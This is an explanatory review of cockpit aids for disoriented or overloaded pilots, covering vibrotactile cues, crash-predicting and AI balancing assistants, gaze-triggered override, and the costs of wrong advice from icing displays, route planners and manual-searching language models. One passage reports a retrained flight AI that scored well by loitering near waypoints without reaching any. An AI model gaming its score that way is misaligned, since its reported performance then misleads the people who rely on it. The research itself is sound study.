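Vibration can reach a pilot whose eyes are busy, but it can't carry much information. According to the developers' slides in the FAA's *Tactile Situation Awareness System (TSAS)*, pitch, roll, airspeed and heading together were "too much" in a Black Hawk. The absence of vibration can mean either that all is well or that a vibrator has failed. In simulator practice for the 1997 flights, one pilot missed the forward cues because the vest fitted badly. The designers placed two vibrators at each position partly so that a single failure would not stop the cue. Speech can give an exact command, but Kim and Kirollos cite studies in which poorly designed sounds brought no benefit or distracted pilots.

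The chair and the helicopter vest both vibrate on the side towards which the person is tipping or drifting, so the person should move away from the vibration. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Vibrating Vest Helps Combat Flight Deck Disorientation* describes the same convention for an aeroplane's roll. A roll command works the opposite way, because it names the side the pilot has to move towards. In a cockpit with both, a steep right bank would produce vibration on the right and a voice calling "roll left", and a pilot in a hurry might roll towards the vibration.

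McGrath and colleagues ran into a similar problem while designing their vest. When a helicopter drifting left slows down, its acceleration points right. They tried signalling this with a vibration on the right, but it confused the pilot. Instead, they kept all the vibration on the left and lowered the pulse rate to show that the drift was slowing.

Practice seems to work best when people can't manage without the cue. The cue-only group in the chair had about 40 minutes with the vibrators on the first day, but because they were upright, they could balance by feel and probably paid little attention to the vibration. For the same reason, a pilot who practises with a vest in clear weather may learn little about using it in cloud. The helicopter pilots had practised in a simulator and then flown with their outside view blurred.

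How long the effects of such practice last also matters, because the armed forces that Kim and Kirollos list repeat disorientation training only every one to five years. People in an earlier Brandeis experiment kept their skill at balancing the chair for several months, but they had learned it without vibrators.

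## AI assistants for disoriented pilots

The vibrators in the rotation chair signalled which way a person had tipped, but the person still had to work out how far to push the joystick. A computer that receives the chair's angle and speed can calculate this and give a command cue, and it can wait to do so until the person is in trouble. To develop such assistants, researchers at Brandeis and Colorado State University began with a program that predicts crashes, then added arrows on a screen, and later moved to a simple flight simulator.

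### Predicting a crash 0.8 seconds ahead

In *Crash Prediction Using Deep Learning in a Disorienting Spaceflight Analog Balancing Task*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained the predictor on recordings of 34 blindfolded people balancing the chair while lying on their backs. The predictor is a neural network suited to sequences. It uses one second of data on the chair's angle, its speed and the joystick to estimate whether the chair will reach the 60-degree crash limit within the next 0.8 seconds.

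Given a random sample that led to a crash and a random safe one, the program rates the first as more dangerous 99 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues considered a missed crash far worse than a false alarm, so they set the alert threshold low enough to catch 95 per cent of the dangerous samples. At that setting only about half the alerts were correct because, as with collision warnings in cars, dangerous moments are rare.

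The program did worst when the chair had stayed near the balance point and the person seemed safest, missing more than 46 per cent of the dangerous samples. The person went on to push a falling chair further from balance after two-thirds of all the samples the program missed, compared with one-third of those it caught. Wang and colleagues attribute these sudden wrong pushes to disorientation. They will be hard to predict from the past movements of the chair and joystick alone.

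Even a true alert leaves little time to respond. Wang and colleagues used the chair's position and speed 0.8 seconds before each crash to calculate how many crashes could still be avoided after various delays.

| Delay before someone or something acts | Crashes still avoidable |
|---|---|
| None | 80.7% |
| 0.2 seconds | 55.4% |
| 0.4 seconds | 30.3% |
| 0.6 seconds | 8.5% |
| 0.8 seconds | 0% |

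People need about 0.4 seconds to respond to a cue with a joystick, so a warning could prevent at most three crashes in ten. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI might take control briefly. The simplified rule given earlier supports this suggestion. If half the alerts are true, and the machine averts 81 per cent of real crashes while the warned person averts 30 per cent, override is better whenever a crash is more than about twice as bad as a false intervention. That holds even if the person would have ignored every false alert.

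The paper also reports that predictions made only 0.4 seconds ahead are much more reliable, with 92 per cent of alerts true. But according to its table, even instant action at that point would come too late for 70 per cent of crashes. An override that waited for the more reliable predictions would miss more than half the crashes it could have prevented by acting earlier. All these figures come from recordings, and nobody in this study balanced the chair with the predictor running.

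### Arrows for a pendulum made of dots

*Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (Mannan, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) uses the predictor in an on-screen task instead of in the chair. A circular patch of dots rotates like a pendulum balanced on its end, with the same equation of motion and crash limits as the chair. From one frame to the next, half the dots turn with the pendulum and the other half jump at random.

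Mannan and Krishnaswamy (2025) explain the effect in *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing*. A viewer can see how fast the pattern is turning but struggles to tell how far it has turned from upright. The blindfolded people in the chair had much the same problem, and people drift and crash in similar ways in both tasks.

The assistance works in four steps:

1. The predictor estimates the probability of a crash from the recent motion.
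2. The system offers help if that probability is above 0.8 and the pendulum is more than 12 degrees from balance, or if it is more than 15 degrees from balance whatever the predictor's estimate.
3. A second program, the assistant, works out which way to push the joystick.
4. An arrow pointing left or right appears on the screen, and the person decides whether to follow it.

Mannan and colleagues set the probability as high as 0.8 because the predictor gave so many false alarms. The second half of the trigger, however, means that the prediction matters only between 12 and 15 degrees of tilt. An arrow never appears below 12 degrees and always appears beyond 15, so for most of the pendulum's range the system is a tilt alarm that also indicates a direction.

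The alarm also comes late. By the equation of motion, a pendulum at rest 15 degrees from balance will crash in about two-thirds of a second if nobody moves the joystick, and sooner if it is already falling. A person who takes 0.4 seconds to respond uses most of that time.

A pilot with the leans has a strong bodily sensation that contradicts the arrow. Someone watching the dots is short of information but sits still in front of a screen and has no such sensation, so people may follow an arrow more readily in this task than they would in cloud.

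### Learning by trial and error or from people

Mannan and colleagues built two families of assistant to find out whether disoriented people would take advice more readily from a program that balances as people do, even if it balances less well.

The first family used reinforcement learning, in which a program practises in a simulation and adjusts its behaviour to raise a score. The score was zero within 30 degrees of the balance point. Beyond that, it fell as the pendulum's distance, its speed and the size of the joystick movement increased. Two of these programs, named SAC and DDPG after their algorithms, learned to turn straight to the balance point and stay there. A third, SAC-AIRL, instead inferred its scoring rule from recordings of people who balanced the chair well.

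The second family of programs learned to predict a person's next joystick movement from recordings of people in the chair. Like people, these programs balance with small, intermittent pushes and wobble around the balance point.

The researchers chose among 26 candidate assistants by testing them on six simulated pilots, which were neural networks that imitated good, middling and poor human balancers. Three were trained on data from the chair and three on data from the dots. Each simulated pilot accepted 80 per cent of the advice and carried it out slightly inaccurately, after about 0.4 seconds. Nobody had measured how often disoriented people follow such advice, so the 80 per cent came from studies of other tasks.

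The researchers ran 468 trials of 30 seconds. Without help, the six simulated pilots crashed 123 times in total over three trials each. They crashed 37 times with the SAC-AIRL assistant and 48 times with the SAC assistant. The assistants trained on human movements did much worse. With one of these, an LSTM that had learned from skilled balancers, the pilots crashed 125 times, about as often as without help.

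In the dissertation, Mannan reports that the program that was arguably best at balancing alone was not the most effective assistant for any of the simulated pilots. One likely reason is that pilots act on advice late and imprecisely, so the best push when the advice is given may be the wrong one 0.4 seconds later.

### Twenty people and five assistants

Five assistants advanced to a test with 20 people, who attended two sessions about a week apart. In the first session, each person balanced the dots alone, then with arrows. The assistant then controlled the pendulum while the person moved the joystick to show what they would have done. The computer recorded every moment when the two pushed in opposite directions, and the researchers used these disagreements to retrain the assistant.

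In the second session, people balanced alone, then with a different type of assistant, and finally with a retrained copy of that assistant. Each stage had three 30-second trials, and only four people worked with each type of assistant in a session.

The table compares the simulated results with what people did and reported. The trust ratings come from the second session, before people encountered the retrained copy.

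| Assistant | What it learned from | Crashes by simulated pilots (123 unaided) | Average number of disagreements logged | People reporting high trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Trial and error | 48 | 69 | 1 of 4 |
| DDPG | Trial and error | 55 | 132 | 0 of 4 |
| SAC-AIRL | Trial and error, with a score inferred from people | 37 | 59 | 0 of 4 |
| MLP | Recordings of people at all skill levels | 91 | 28 | 2 of 4 |
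| LSTM | Recordings of skilled people | 125 | 28 | 2 of 4 |

The assistants that helped the simulated pilots most were the ones people disagreed with most and trusted least. In the first session, these assistants also reduced real people's crashes more than the human-trained assistants did. But each group had only four people, so one unusual person could change a result. Disagreements with DDPG, for example, had a standard deviation of 164, which was larger than their average.

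There is another reason to doubt how much the arrows helped. Mannan and colleagues combined crashes, distance from balance, joystick errors and recoveries into one score, and found no statistically significant difference between people's unaided and assisted trials in the second session. They present this as a sign that people were not simply improving with practice, but it also means that the advice made no detectable difference to the score across the five assistants together.

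People also followed the advice far less often than the simulated pilots had. Mannan and colleagues counted advice as followed if the joystick moved in the suggested direction within 0.45 seconds, which happened about 44 per cent of the time. This measure is rough because it misses people who reacted a little late and counts people who would have moved the joystick that way anyway. Still, 44 per cent is about half the rate assumed in the simulations, so the simulated results probably overstate how much the assistants can help people.

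Reported trust was a poor guide to whether people complied. They followed DDPG 53 per cent of the time and SAC-AIRL 51 per cent, though nobody reported high trust in the original version of either and only one person in four did after retraining. Two people in four reported high trust in the original version of MLP, but people followed it only 32 per cent of the time. Part of the gap in compliance may come from how compliance was measured, because DDPG tends to call for long, steady pushes, which are easier to match than brief ones.

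### Retraining on a disoriented person's corrections

Of the 20 people, 14 preferred the retrained assistant, three preferred the original, and three had no preference. Eight reported low trust in the original, and five reported low trust in the retrained assistant. However, people followed the retrained assistant's advice slightly less often than the original's. They also always used the retrained assistant last, when they had more practice with that type of assistant, so some of the preference may be due to familiarity.

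A more serious worry is that people gave the corrections while watching the half-random dots. Mannan and Krishnaswamy say this was deliberate, so that the program would learn from someone who was disoriented. But the program is useful because it does not share the person's errors. If training makes its advice match a disoriented person's judgment more often, it may become less able to correct those errors.

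The results give some support to that worry. After retraining, the reinforcement-learning assistants often lost their advantage in preventing crashes. But the human-trained assistants became better at helping people reduce speed and wobble, so learning from corrections was not always harmful.

Results also favoured retraining in an earlier study with nine people, *Embodying Human-Like Modes of Balance Control Through Human-In-the-Loop Dyadic Learning* (Mannan, Vimal and colleagues, 2024). An assistant trained on skilled balancers reduced people's crashes and wrong pushes, and a retrained version improved most measures a little more. However, the retrained version was hardly better than the original when it balanced alone, and was worse on some measures.

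The same paper explains why the group advises the pilot instead of taking over. A program may balance perfectly but have no information about other vehicles nearby, so a person has to stay in control to make such judgements. This argument is good when the pilot has a minute to spare, but weaker when the vehicle is two-thirds of a second from a crash, because the pilot then has no time to judge anything.

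### An arrow and a ghost plane

For the dissertation, Mannan replaced the one-axis task with one closer to flying. Twenty-six people flew a simulated aeroplane through floating waypoints in a fixed order, controlling only pitch and roll at constant speed. They saw the aeroplane from behind and had an artificial horizon on the screen, so this display, unlike the dots, showed the aircraft's attitude. The study is therefore better evidence about how to guide a busy pilot than about disorientation.

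Mannan tested two kinds of cue. A three-dimensional arrow pointed towards the next waypoint but did not show how to fly there. A "ghost plane", a second aeroplane drawn on the screen, showed the manoeuvre that a trained AI would make, and the person tried to match it. Both ideas came from a project that helps health workers use an ultrasound probe, where an arrow points to a vein or a ghost probe shows the angle to copy.

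People flew for five minutes at a time, first alone, then with each cue. They returned after a week or more to fly alone again and with a ghost plane whose AI had been trained further on human flights. The ghost plane was always visible in one run, and in another it appeared only when the predicted chance of a crash in the next half-second was at least 30 per cent or the waypoint had been out of view for 30 seconds.

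People rated their trust from 1 to 7. They rated the effect on their own performance on a similar scale, where 4 meant no effect.

| Help | Trust | Perceived effect | Waypoints collected, compared with flying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 5.50 | 5.69 | Significantly more |
| Ghost plane | 3.73 | 4.04 | No significant change |
| Retrained ghost plane | 3.38 | 4.00 | No significant change |
| Retrained ghost plane, only when needed | 4.00 | 4.65 | No significant change |

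None of the four aids significantly changed the number of crashes. All of them helped people hold a steadier course towards the waypoints, and the arrow also reduced mental effort and frustration. The arrow was the most trusted and most useful aid, and it needed no trained AI, since any program that knows the positions of the aeroplane and the waypoint can draw an arrow between them.

The ghost plane lowered the peak g-force, but people spent more time upside down with the original version, and both continuous versions led them to push the stick to its extremes more often. They may have been copying the AI behind the ghost plane, which in a test flight held the stick at more than 90 per cent of its travel for three-quarters of the time and flew upside down for 16 per cent. Copying can't be the whole explanation, though, because extreme stick movements also increased with the arrow.

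About 84 per cent of people preferred the ghost plane that appeared only when needed to the one that was always there, which they described as distracting and hard to follow. Mannan had predicted that showing it only when needed would also lead to fewer crashes, but it did not. This is unsurprising, because a cue that appears half a second before a crash leaves a person with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds almost no time to respond.

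Mannan also divided people by skill, based on their first unaided flight. The 12 intermediates gained most from the ghost plane, while the four experts tended to do worse with it but rated it helpful. The ghost plane may have harmed the experts without their noticing, but anyone placed in that group partly through luck would probably have done worse on the next flight with or without it.

### Why retraining did not raise trust

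Average trust in the ghost plane fell from 3.73 to 3.38 once its AI had learned from human flights, though the drop was not statistically significant. Mannan had expected trust to rise.

Mannan's explanation is that the retraining failed to make the AI fly more like a person. On a measure of distance from skilled human flying, the retrained version scored 11.56, compared with 10.62 for the original. An alternative version came closer, at 10.24, but completed the course only twice in five minutes, compared with seven times for the original. Mannan used a version that could still do the task.

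The choice of training flights may have contributed. The retrained AI learned from successful flights that people had made with the arrow or the ghost plane on the screen, so some of its "human" examples showed people trying to copy the machine. The measure, however, compared the AI with experts flying alone.

In another unsuccessful attempt, a version trained on every assisted flight, including the failures, scored higher than the original without collecting a single waypoint. The simulator gave credit for being near a waypoint, so a program could keep scoring without reaching one.

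There is better evidence that the timing of the help affected trust than that the style of flying did. Both later assisted runs used the same retrained AI, and people flew them in varying order. Trust was 3.38 when the ghost plane was always visible and 4.00 when it appeared only when needed, a statistically significant difference. Even the higher score was well below trust in the arrow.

### Air-Guardian: comparing where pilot and program look

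All these assistants leave the pilot in control. *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) describes Air-Guardian, an assistant built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that can take over and tracks the pilot's eyes to determine when to do so.

A neural network trained on expert flights receives the same view as the pilot and computes its own control command. A saliency map marks the parts of the image that most influenced the network, and an eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. If the centre of the map and the centre of the pilot's gaze are further apart than a set threshold, the guardian intervenes. Otherwise the pilot flies.

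In theory, this is a form of blending. The system looks for a command close to the pilot's and, when their attention differs, also close to the guardian's, with adjustable weights for each. In the simulator test, however, control switched completely from one to the other, so Yin and colleagues tested override triggered by gaze.

Six people with no training in the task flew a simulated aeroplane through a canyon, ten times with the guardian and ten times without. With the guardian, collisions fell from 46 per cent of flights to 23 per cent. The researchers chose untrained people because their guardian, which had learned from two hours of expert flying, was no better than a professional pilot. The comparison did not include the guardian flying alone, so it can't show whether that would have worked better.

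In a second test, six people flew a real drone towards a red camping chair, eight times with the guardian and eight times without it. With the guardian, the drone's top speed was about 30 per cent lower and its greatest distance from the direct path was about 17 per cent smaller. For at least part of this test, the system used a network that imitated a human pilot to estimate the pilot's gaze instead of measuring it.

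Monitoring a pilot's gaze can reveal trouble before the aircraft does anything wrong, which the crash predictor can't do. It suits distracted pilots best, because disoriented ones may be looking in the right place. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that when pilot and guardian attend to the same place, nothing checks the pilot's commands, and they propose adding safety limits for that case. A guardian designed to check for attention on the view ahead could also wrongly take control from a pilot who is scanning the instruments, as good pilots do.

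The pilot also needs to know whether the guardian is in control. MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* reports that feedback on the system suggested adding an indicator, such as a bar, to show when the guardian takes over. Without one, switching control by gaze makes mode errors more likely, because a pilot could lose and regain control just by glancing away and back.

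*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes later tests of blending on a much larger aircraft, a modified F-16 fighter, in which software mixed the pilot's commands for roll rate and g-force with those of a backup controller. The system completed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. It works from the state of the aircraft, so it can restrain a pilot even when they are looking in the right place. However, the test pilots knew they were challenging the limits, which a disoriented pilot would not.

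### Detecting disorientation itself

None of these systems detects disorientation. The crash predictor and the arrows respond to the motion of the chair or the dots, and Air-Guardian responds to gaze. Yet the kind of help a pilot can use depends on whether they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious.

One approach is to calculate what motion the pilot is probably sensing. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for NASA by Ronald Daiker and others, which combined a model of the inner ear with the aircraft's dynamics and sensor data to predict disorientation and warn the pilot. A model like this could flag a slow roll that the inner ear's canals would miss, but it could not detect whether the pilot had already noticed the illusion and was flying correctly by instruments.

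An assistant could also watch for pushes in the wrong direction. Vimal, DiZio and colleagues (2026), in *Super-additive multi-dimensional self-balancing deficit*, suggest monitoring these in real time, because they shorten the time left for recovery. But their results show that a monitor that counted wrong pushes would have difficulty telling a disoriented pilot from an overloaded one. Twelve people balanced the chair sitting upright with one axis to control, sitting upright with two at once, and lying back with one. Compared with the first condition, wrong pushes rose by 90 per cent when people lay back and lost their sense of tilt, and by 110 per cent when they sat upright, with gravity to guide them, but had a second axis to control.

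The second axis also limits how far the dot experiments apply to aircraft. Blindfolded people crashed roughly 500 per cent more often in two axes than in one. Seeing the room cut their errors by only about 15 per cent in two axes, compared with 65 per cent when they lay back and balanced in one. An arrow is a more direct instruction than a view of a room, but a left or right arrow that helps with one axis may not help a pilot who has to control pitch and roll together. In a second experiment, practice over two days cut crashes in two axes by more than 80 per cent.

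None of these studies tested cueing, shared control and override on the same people in the same emergency. Mannan leaves the choice between advising and taking over to future work. For cars, *Toward AI standardization* (2025) proposes an AI that first advises the driver, then nudges the steering if the driver ignores its alerts, and takes full control only to prevent a collision. In the chair, an assistant would usually have to skip the early steps.

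## Advice that can be wrong: from icing displays to language models in the cockpit

The vibration in the rotation chair always matched the chair's true angle, so the main worry was that people would not act on it. Advisors in real cockpits make mistakes, and a pilot who follows mistaken advice may end up worse off than one who received none. An experiment on in-flight icing measured how much harm mistaken advice does.

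### Wing ice and tailplane ice

Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, and the two need nearly opposite responses. A stalled wing has lost much of its lift because the air no longer follows its upper surface, and the pilot recovers by pushing the controls forward to lower the nose and adding power. The tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, normally pushes the tail down, which keeps the nose up. When it stalls, the nose drops, and the pilot has to pull the controls back and retract the flaps, the panels that extend from the wing for landing. In either case, moving the controls the wrong way makes the stall worse.

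Pilots often can't see which problem they have. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, describe a survey in which 93 per cent of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. The tailplane is not always visible from the cockpit. (The researchers had sent out 6,407 questionnaires, so the pilots who replied may not be typical.)

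The same project was developing a system that treats the whole aircraft as an ice sensor. A neural network uses the way the aircraft is flying to estimate how much ice has degraded it. Such a system can wrongly attribute other effects to ice. In the project's simulations, sinking air in long atmospheric waves reduced the aircraft's performance much as ice does.

### Status against command in the simulator

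In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two ways of presenting such a system's advice. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane, and four with no ice. The simulator shook the airframe or the controls as real ice would, so an attentive pilot had some evidence besides the display.

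Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing how to respond. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) write in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that the command display also gave the type of icing, but Bragg and colleagues mention only the response. The information displayed was right 70 per cent of the time.

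Pilots stalled in 30 per cent of cases without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. Bragg and colleagues give these rates for the two displays combined, but Sarter and Schroeder report that both displays helped when accurate and were worse than no aid when inaccurate. Inaccurate information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

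According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots who went wrong were mostly following the display even though the shaking they could feel contradicted it. A pilot disoriented by the leans should trust the instruments over bodily sensation, but these pilots should have trusted the shaking over the display. Telling pilots simply to trust their instruments, or their senses, would therefore fail in one of the two cases.

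A wrong command probably does more harm than a wrong status report because it removes a step at which the pilot might catch the error. A pilot who reads "tailplane ice" still has to recall what to do about it, and may notice in doing so that the shaking is in the wrong place. A pilot told to pull back can act without thinking about the cause. The command is also harder to check, because it gives the pilot nothing to compare with the shaking before acting, as a report of tailplane ice would. In unfamiliar icing, pilots don't know what the shaking should feel like, so even a status display is hard to check.

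Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A year later, Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, took a less firm position. They suggested commands for urgent problems such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and status displays where there is more time or where a wrong action would have very severe consequences. An icing stall on the approach to a runway is both urgent and very dangerous to mishandle, so their suggestion doesn't settle which display to use in the case that prompted it.

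In the rejected take-off, the command "Go" worked better than a status message, probably because the correct response changes at V1 and a computer can track the speed better than a busy pilot. In icing, pilots can learn beforehand which response goes with each location of the ice, so a command saves them little work and removes a chance to notice when the system is wrong.

### How reliable does an aid have to be?

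The stall rates allow a rough calculation. Let G be the number of stalls that correct advice prevents in every 100 cases, L the number that wrong advice adds, and R the proportion of advice that is correct. The aid does more good than harm if RG > (1 − R)L, which is the same as

R > L/(G + L).

In the icing experiment, G is about 12 and L about 59, so the aid would have to be right more than about 83 per cent of the time to reduce stalls overall. At 70 per cent, pilots using it would stall in about 39 of every 100 approaches, compared with 30 without it. The calculation assumes that the approaches with wrong advice were otherwise no harder than the rest. It also treats the two displays as one. The threshold for commands alone was probably higher, unless correct commands also helped more.

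The best-known general estimate of the break-even point is lower, at about 70 per cent. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reached it in 2007 by pooling the results of 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. By the formula above, an aid breaks even at 70 per cent if a piece of wrong advice does a little over twice as much harm as a correct piece does good. In the icing simulator, the ratio was about five. The 70 per cent figure is an average over many tasks, so it can't serve as a threshold for any particular aid.

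A single percentage also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes the aid makes. False alarms lead people to discount alerts, while misses lead them to keep checking the raw readings even when there is no alert, which is safer but takes attention from other work. An icing aid can also name the wrong surface, which may be worse than a miss because a pilot who has just read "wing ice" has a reason to explain away shaking that an unwarned pilot could still interpret correctly.

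Reliability measured in a simulator may not carry over to ordinary flying either. Sixteen of the 20 approaches in the experiment had ice. Where ice is rarer, a larger share of the alerts will be false, just as most collision warnings in cars would be false because collisions are rare.

### Why people don't check

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it properly. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments in which people managed a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of participants followed it in one experiment and 75 per cent in the other. Most of those who followed it had not checked every reading that would have exposed the error. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, were the least inclined to check.

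Manzey and colleagues then used the same kind of task to compare three aids with different degrees of automation. One only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried out the repair once the operator confirmed it. The study divided 56 engineering students among the three aids and a manual condition. Those with an aid could check most of its diagnoses by opening two to four readings. Automation bias appeared with all three aids, and the researchers found no sign that it depended on how much the aid did.

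That seems to conflict with the icing result, but checking took more effort in the life-support task, where everyone had to click through readings to test a diagnosis, whichever aid they had. In the icing simulator, pilots felt the contrary evidence through the seat and the controls without any effort, and those with a status display still had a reason to think about it. So a status display is probably safer only where the operator has something at hand to compare it with.

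In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. They also found that people made the same mistake for different reasons. Some never opened the readings, some opened them and discounted what they found, and some seem to have looked at the contradictory figures without taking them in. Forcing operators to open every reading would help only the first group.

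A pilot in an emergency is in a bad position to check advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention, as they normally do when a pilot is flying alone and dealing with a fault.

### What an early suggestion does to the search for a plan

With more time, pilots can look for alternatives before they accept a machine's advice. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) examined whether they do. Thirty airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute an aircraft around storms with a computer's help. Ten sketched every route themselves, and the computer calculated fuel and arrival time. Ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they chose,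 such as no turbulence. The last ten saw a suggested route on the screen from the start.

The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, which was a known weakness. In one scenario, this led it to suggest a poor route, an eastern one between two severe thunderstorms that might merge.

| What the pilots did | Sketched every route | Could ask for a route | Saw a suggestion at once |
|---|---|---|---|
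| First storm: chose the computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| First storm: explored more than one route in detail | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Thunderstorm scenario: explored more than one direction in detail | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Thunderstorm scenario: chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

At the first storm, the suggestion clearly narrowed the pilots' search. The suggested route was reasonable, but most of the pilots who sketched their own chose to stay further from the storm. Layton and colleagues attribute this to the sketching itself. To pick the next leg, a pilot had to zoom in on a waypoint, saw how close the direct route passed to the forecast storm, and began to question the forecast. Pilots who saw a finished route on a national map had nothing to prompt that doubt. The researchers admit that they had missed this themselves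 when they designed the scenario.

In the thunderstorm scenario, the pilots who saw a suggestion immediately searched more than anyone else, yet four of them still chose the bad route. Some had worked out the better western route but rejected it because of moderate turbulence on its last third, then returned to the computer's suggestion without examining it as closely. One of them said afterwards that the western route was preferable. They had come to treat the suggestion as the default that other routes had to beat. With ten pilots in each group, a difference of four to one could easily be chance, but the pilots' spoken reasoning supports this explanation.

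Pilots also made mistakes without suggestions. At another storm, four of the ten who sketched went south into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. In the thunderstorm scenario, one of them flew all the way around the weather and used 24 per cent more fuel than necessary. A machine that waited until the pilot had looked at the weather and sketched a rough plan might keep most of the benefit, but only when there are minutes to spare.

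### Showing confidence and reasons

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, point out that people need to form trust in a system and then adjust that trust as the system's performance changes. Knowing that an aid is right 70 per cent of the time is little help with this adjustment, because a pilot can't tell from that figure whether to believe the advice now on the screen.

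McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tried a remedy, which was to show pilots how confident an icing aid was. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half saw a continually updated indication of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which is valuable when the two possible responses are opposites.

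The stall rates from the earlier experiment suggest how much a confidence display could help. Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time on half the approaches and 45 per cent on the other half, or 70 per cent overall. Pilots who always follow it would stall on 39 approaches in 100. If they follow only its confident advice and otherwise fly as they would without an aid, they would stall on about 26, compared with 30 for pilots who have no aid. The improvement comes from knowing when to follow the aid, since it makes as many errors as before. The gain disappears if the aid's confidence doesn't indicate when it is right.

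Explaining the advice may help the operator. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on making a system's inner workings visible to its users. Overall, situation awareness and performance tended to improve. Mental workload did not increase when people were responding to a machine's proposals or supervising it. But results varied with the task, and only two of the experiments concerned civil aviation.

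A later online experiment by Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), reported in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, was less encouraging. In it, 128 people tried to work out which of six ships on a screen was hunting or shadowing their own. An imperfect aid highlighted the most likely ship, and half the participants also saw a written explanation. The aid made people faster and more accurate, although they still fell short of what was possible, and the explanation added little.

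Patton and colleagues suggest that users may not attend to an explanation when a task is hard, because reading it competes with the task. In their experiment the other ships moved only when the participant did, so people could have stopped to read, which a pilot in a stall can't do. A pilot can take in a confidence level at a glance, and it bears directly on whether to follow the advice. It therefore seems the better choice for an emergency, with the reasons available before or afterwards. But none of the experiments here compared the two, and the evidence for confidence displays in icing comes from one simulator study.

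### Assistants that search the manuals

An AI assistant developed at Stanford University and tested with the US Air Force's Test Pilot School is meant for emergencies that leave some time for diagnosis. FlightGlobal reports that it runs on an iPad and searches technical manuals and emergency procedures. It returns guidance within seconds, whereas pilots would normally leaf through checklists to identify a fault.

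The researchers used a flight simulator for failures too dangerous to stage in the air, such as one fault setting off another. Then 24 test-pilot students flew a Learjet 25 business jet through safety scenarios with and without the assistant. The researchers wanted to measure the assistant's effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous faults. FlightGlobal reported that the team was still analysing the results and planned to publish them in an academic paper.

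We may learn little about the danger that the icing experiment exposed by comparing flights with and without an assistant. If each student had asked five questions of an assistant that was right 98 per cent of the time, only two or three of the 120 answers would have been wrong, which is too few to show how pilots respond to wrong answers. Sarter and Schroeder planted errors in 30 per cent of the advice, and a test of a manual-searching assistant would need to do something similar. Test pilots flying planned scenarios also expect trouble, so they may question an answer that a surprised pilot would accept.

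Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, counts more than a dozen companies working on AI for the cockpit, some of which already have products on sale. Their products range from a camera system that looks for collision hazards, which gives a status cue, to Merlin Pilot, which its makers intend to use first as a virtual safety pilot and later as an autonomous pilot.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classes such systems by how authority is divided between human and machine. Level 1 AI assists people, either by gathering and interpreting information (1A) or by supporting their decisions (1B). At level 2, human and machine work as a team, with the human either keeping full authority (2A) or supervising a machine that can decide and act (2B). At level 3, the machine acts with a human stepping in only when alerted (3A) or with no human supervision (3B).

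On this scale, the icing status display would be level 1A and the command display 1B. Both leave the pilot with full authority, yet wrong information roughly tripled the stall rate. At a low level, the machine can't move the controls, but the pilot may still do what it recommends without checking. Regulators would need to look at how people use the advice as well as who has final authority.

### What a language model changes

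Assistants built on language models, programs that generate text in reply to free-form questions, have these problems and some of their own. The icing aid could give only a few messages, so pilots could learn in training what each kind of ice feels like and which mistakes to expect. A language model can make too many different mistakes for pilots to rehearse them all. It can, for example, give the procedure for another version of the aircraft, or leave out a step of the right procedure, in sentences as fluent as those of a correct answer.

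Making the assistant quote the manual word for word prevents invented steps, but it can still quote the wrong page. The pilot then reads a genuine procedure for a fault the aircraft doesn't have. This is the same kind of error the icing aid made, but the manufacturer's wording gives it more authority. Showing the manual's list of symptoms for that fault beside the procedure would let the pilot compare them with the instruments.

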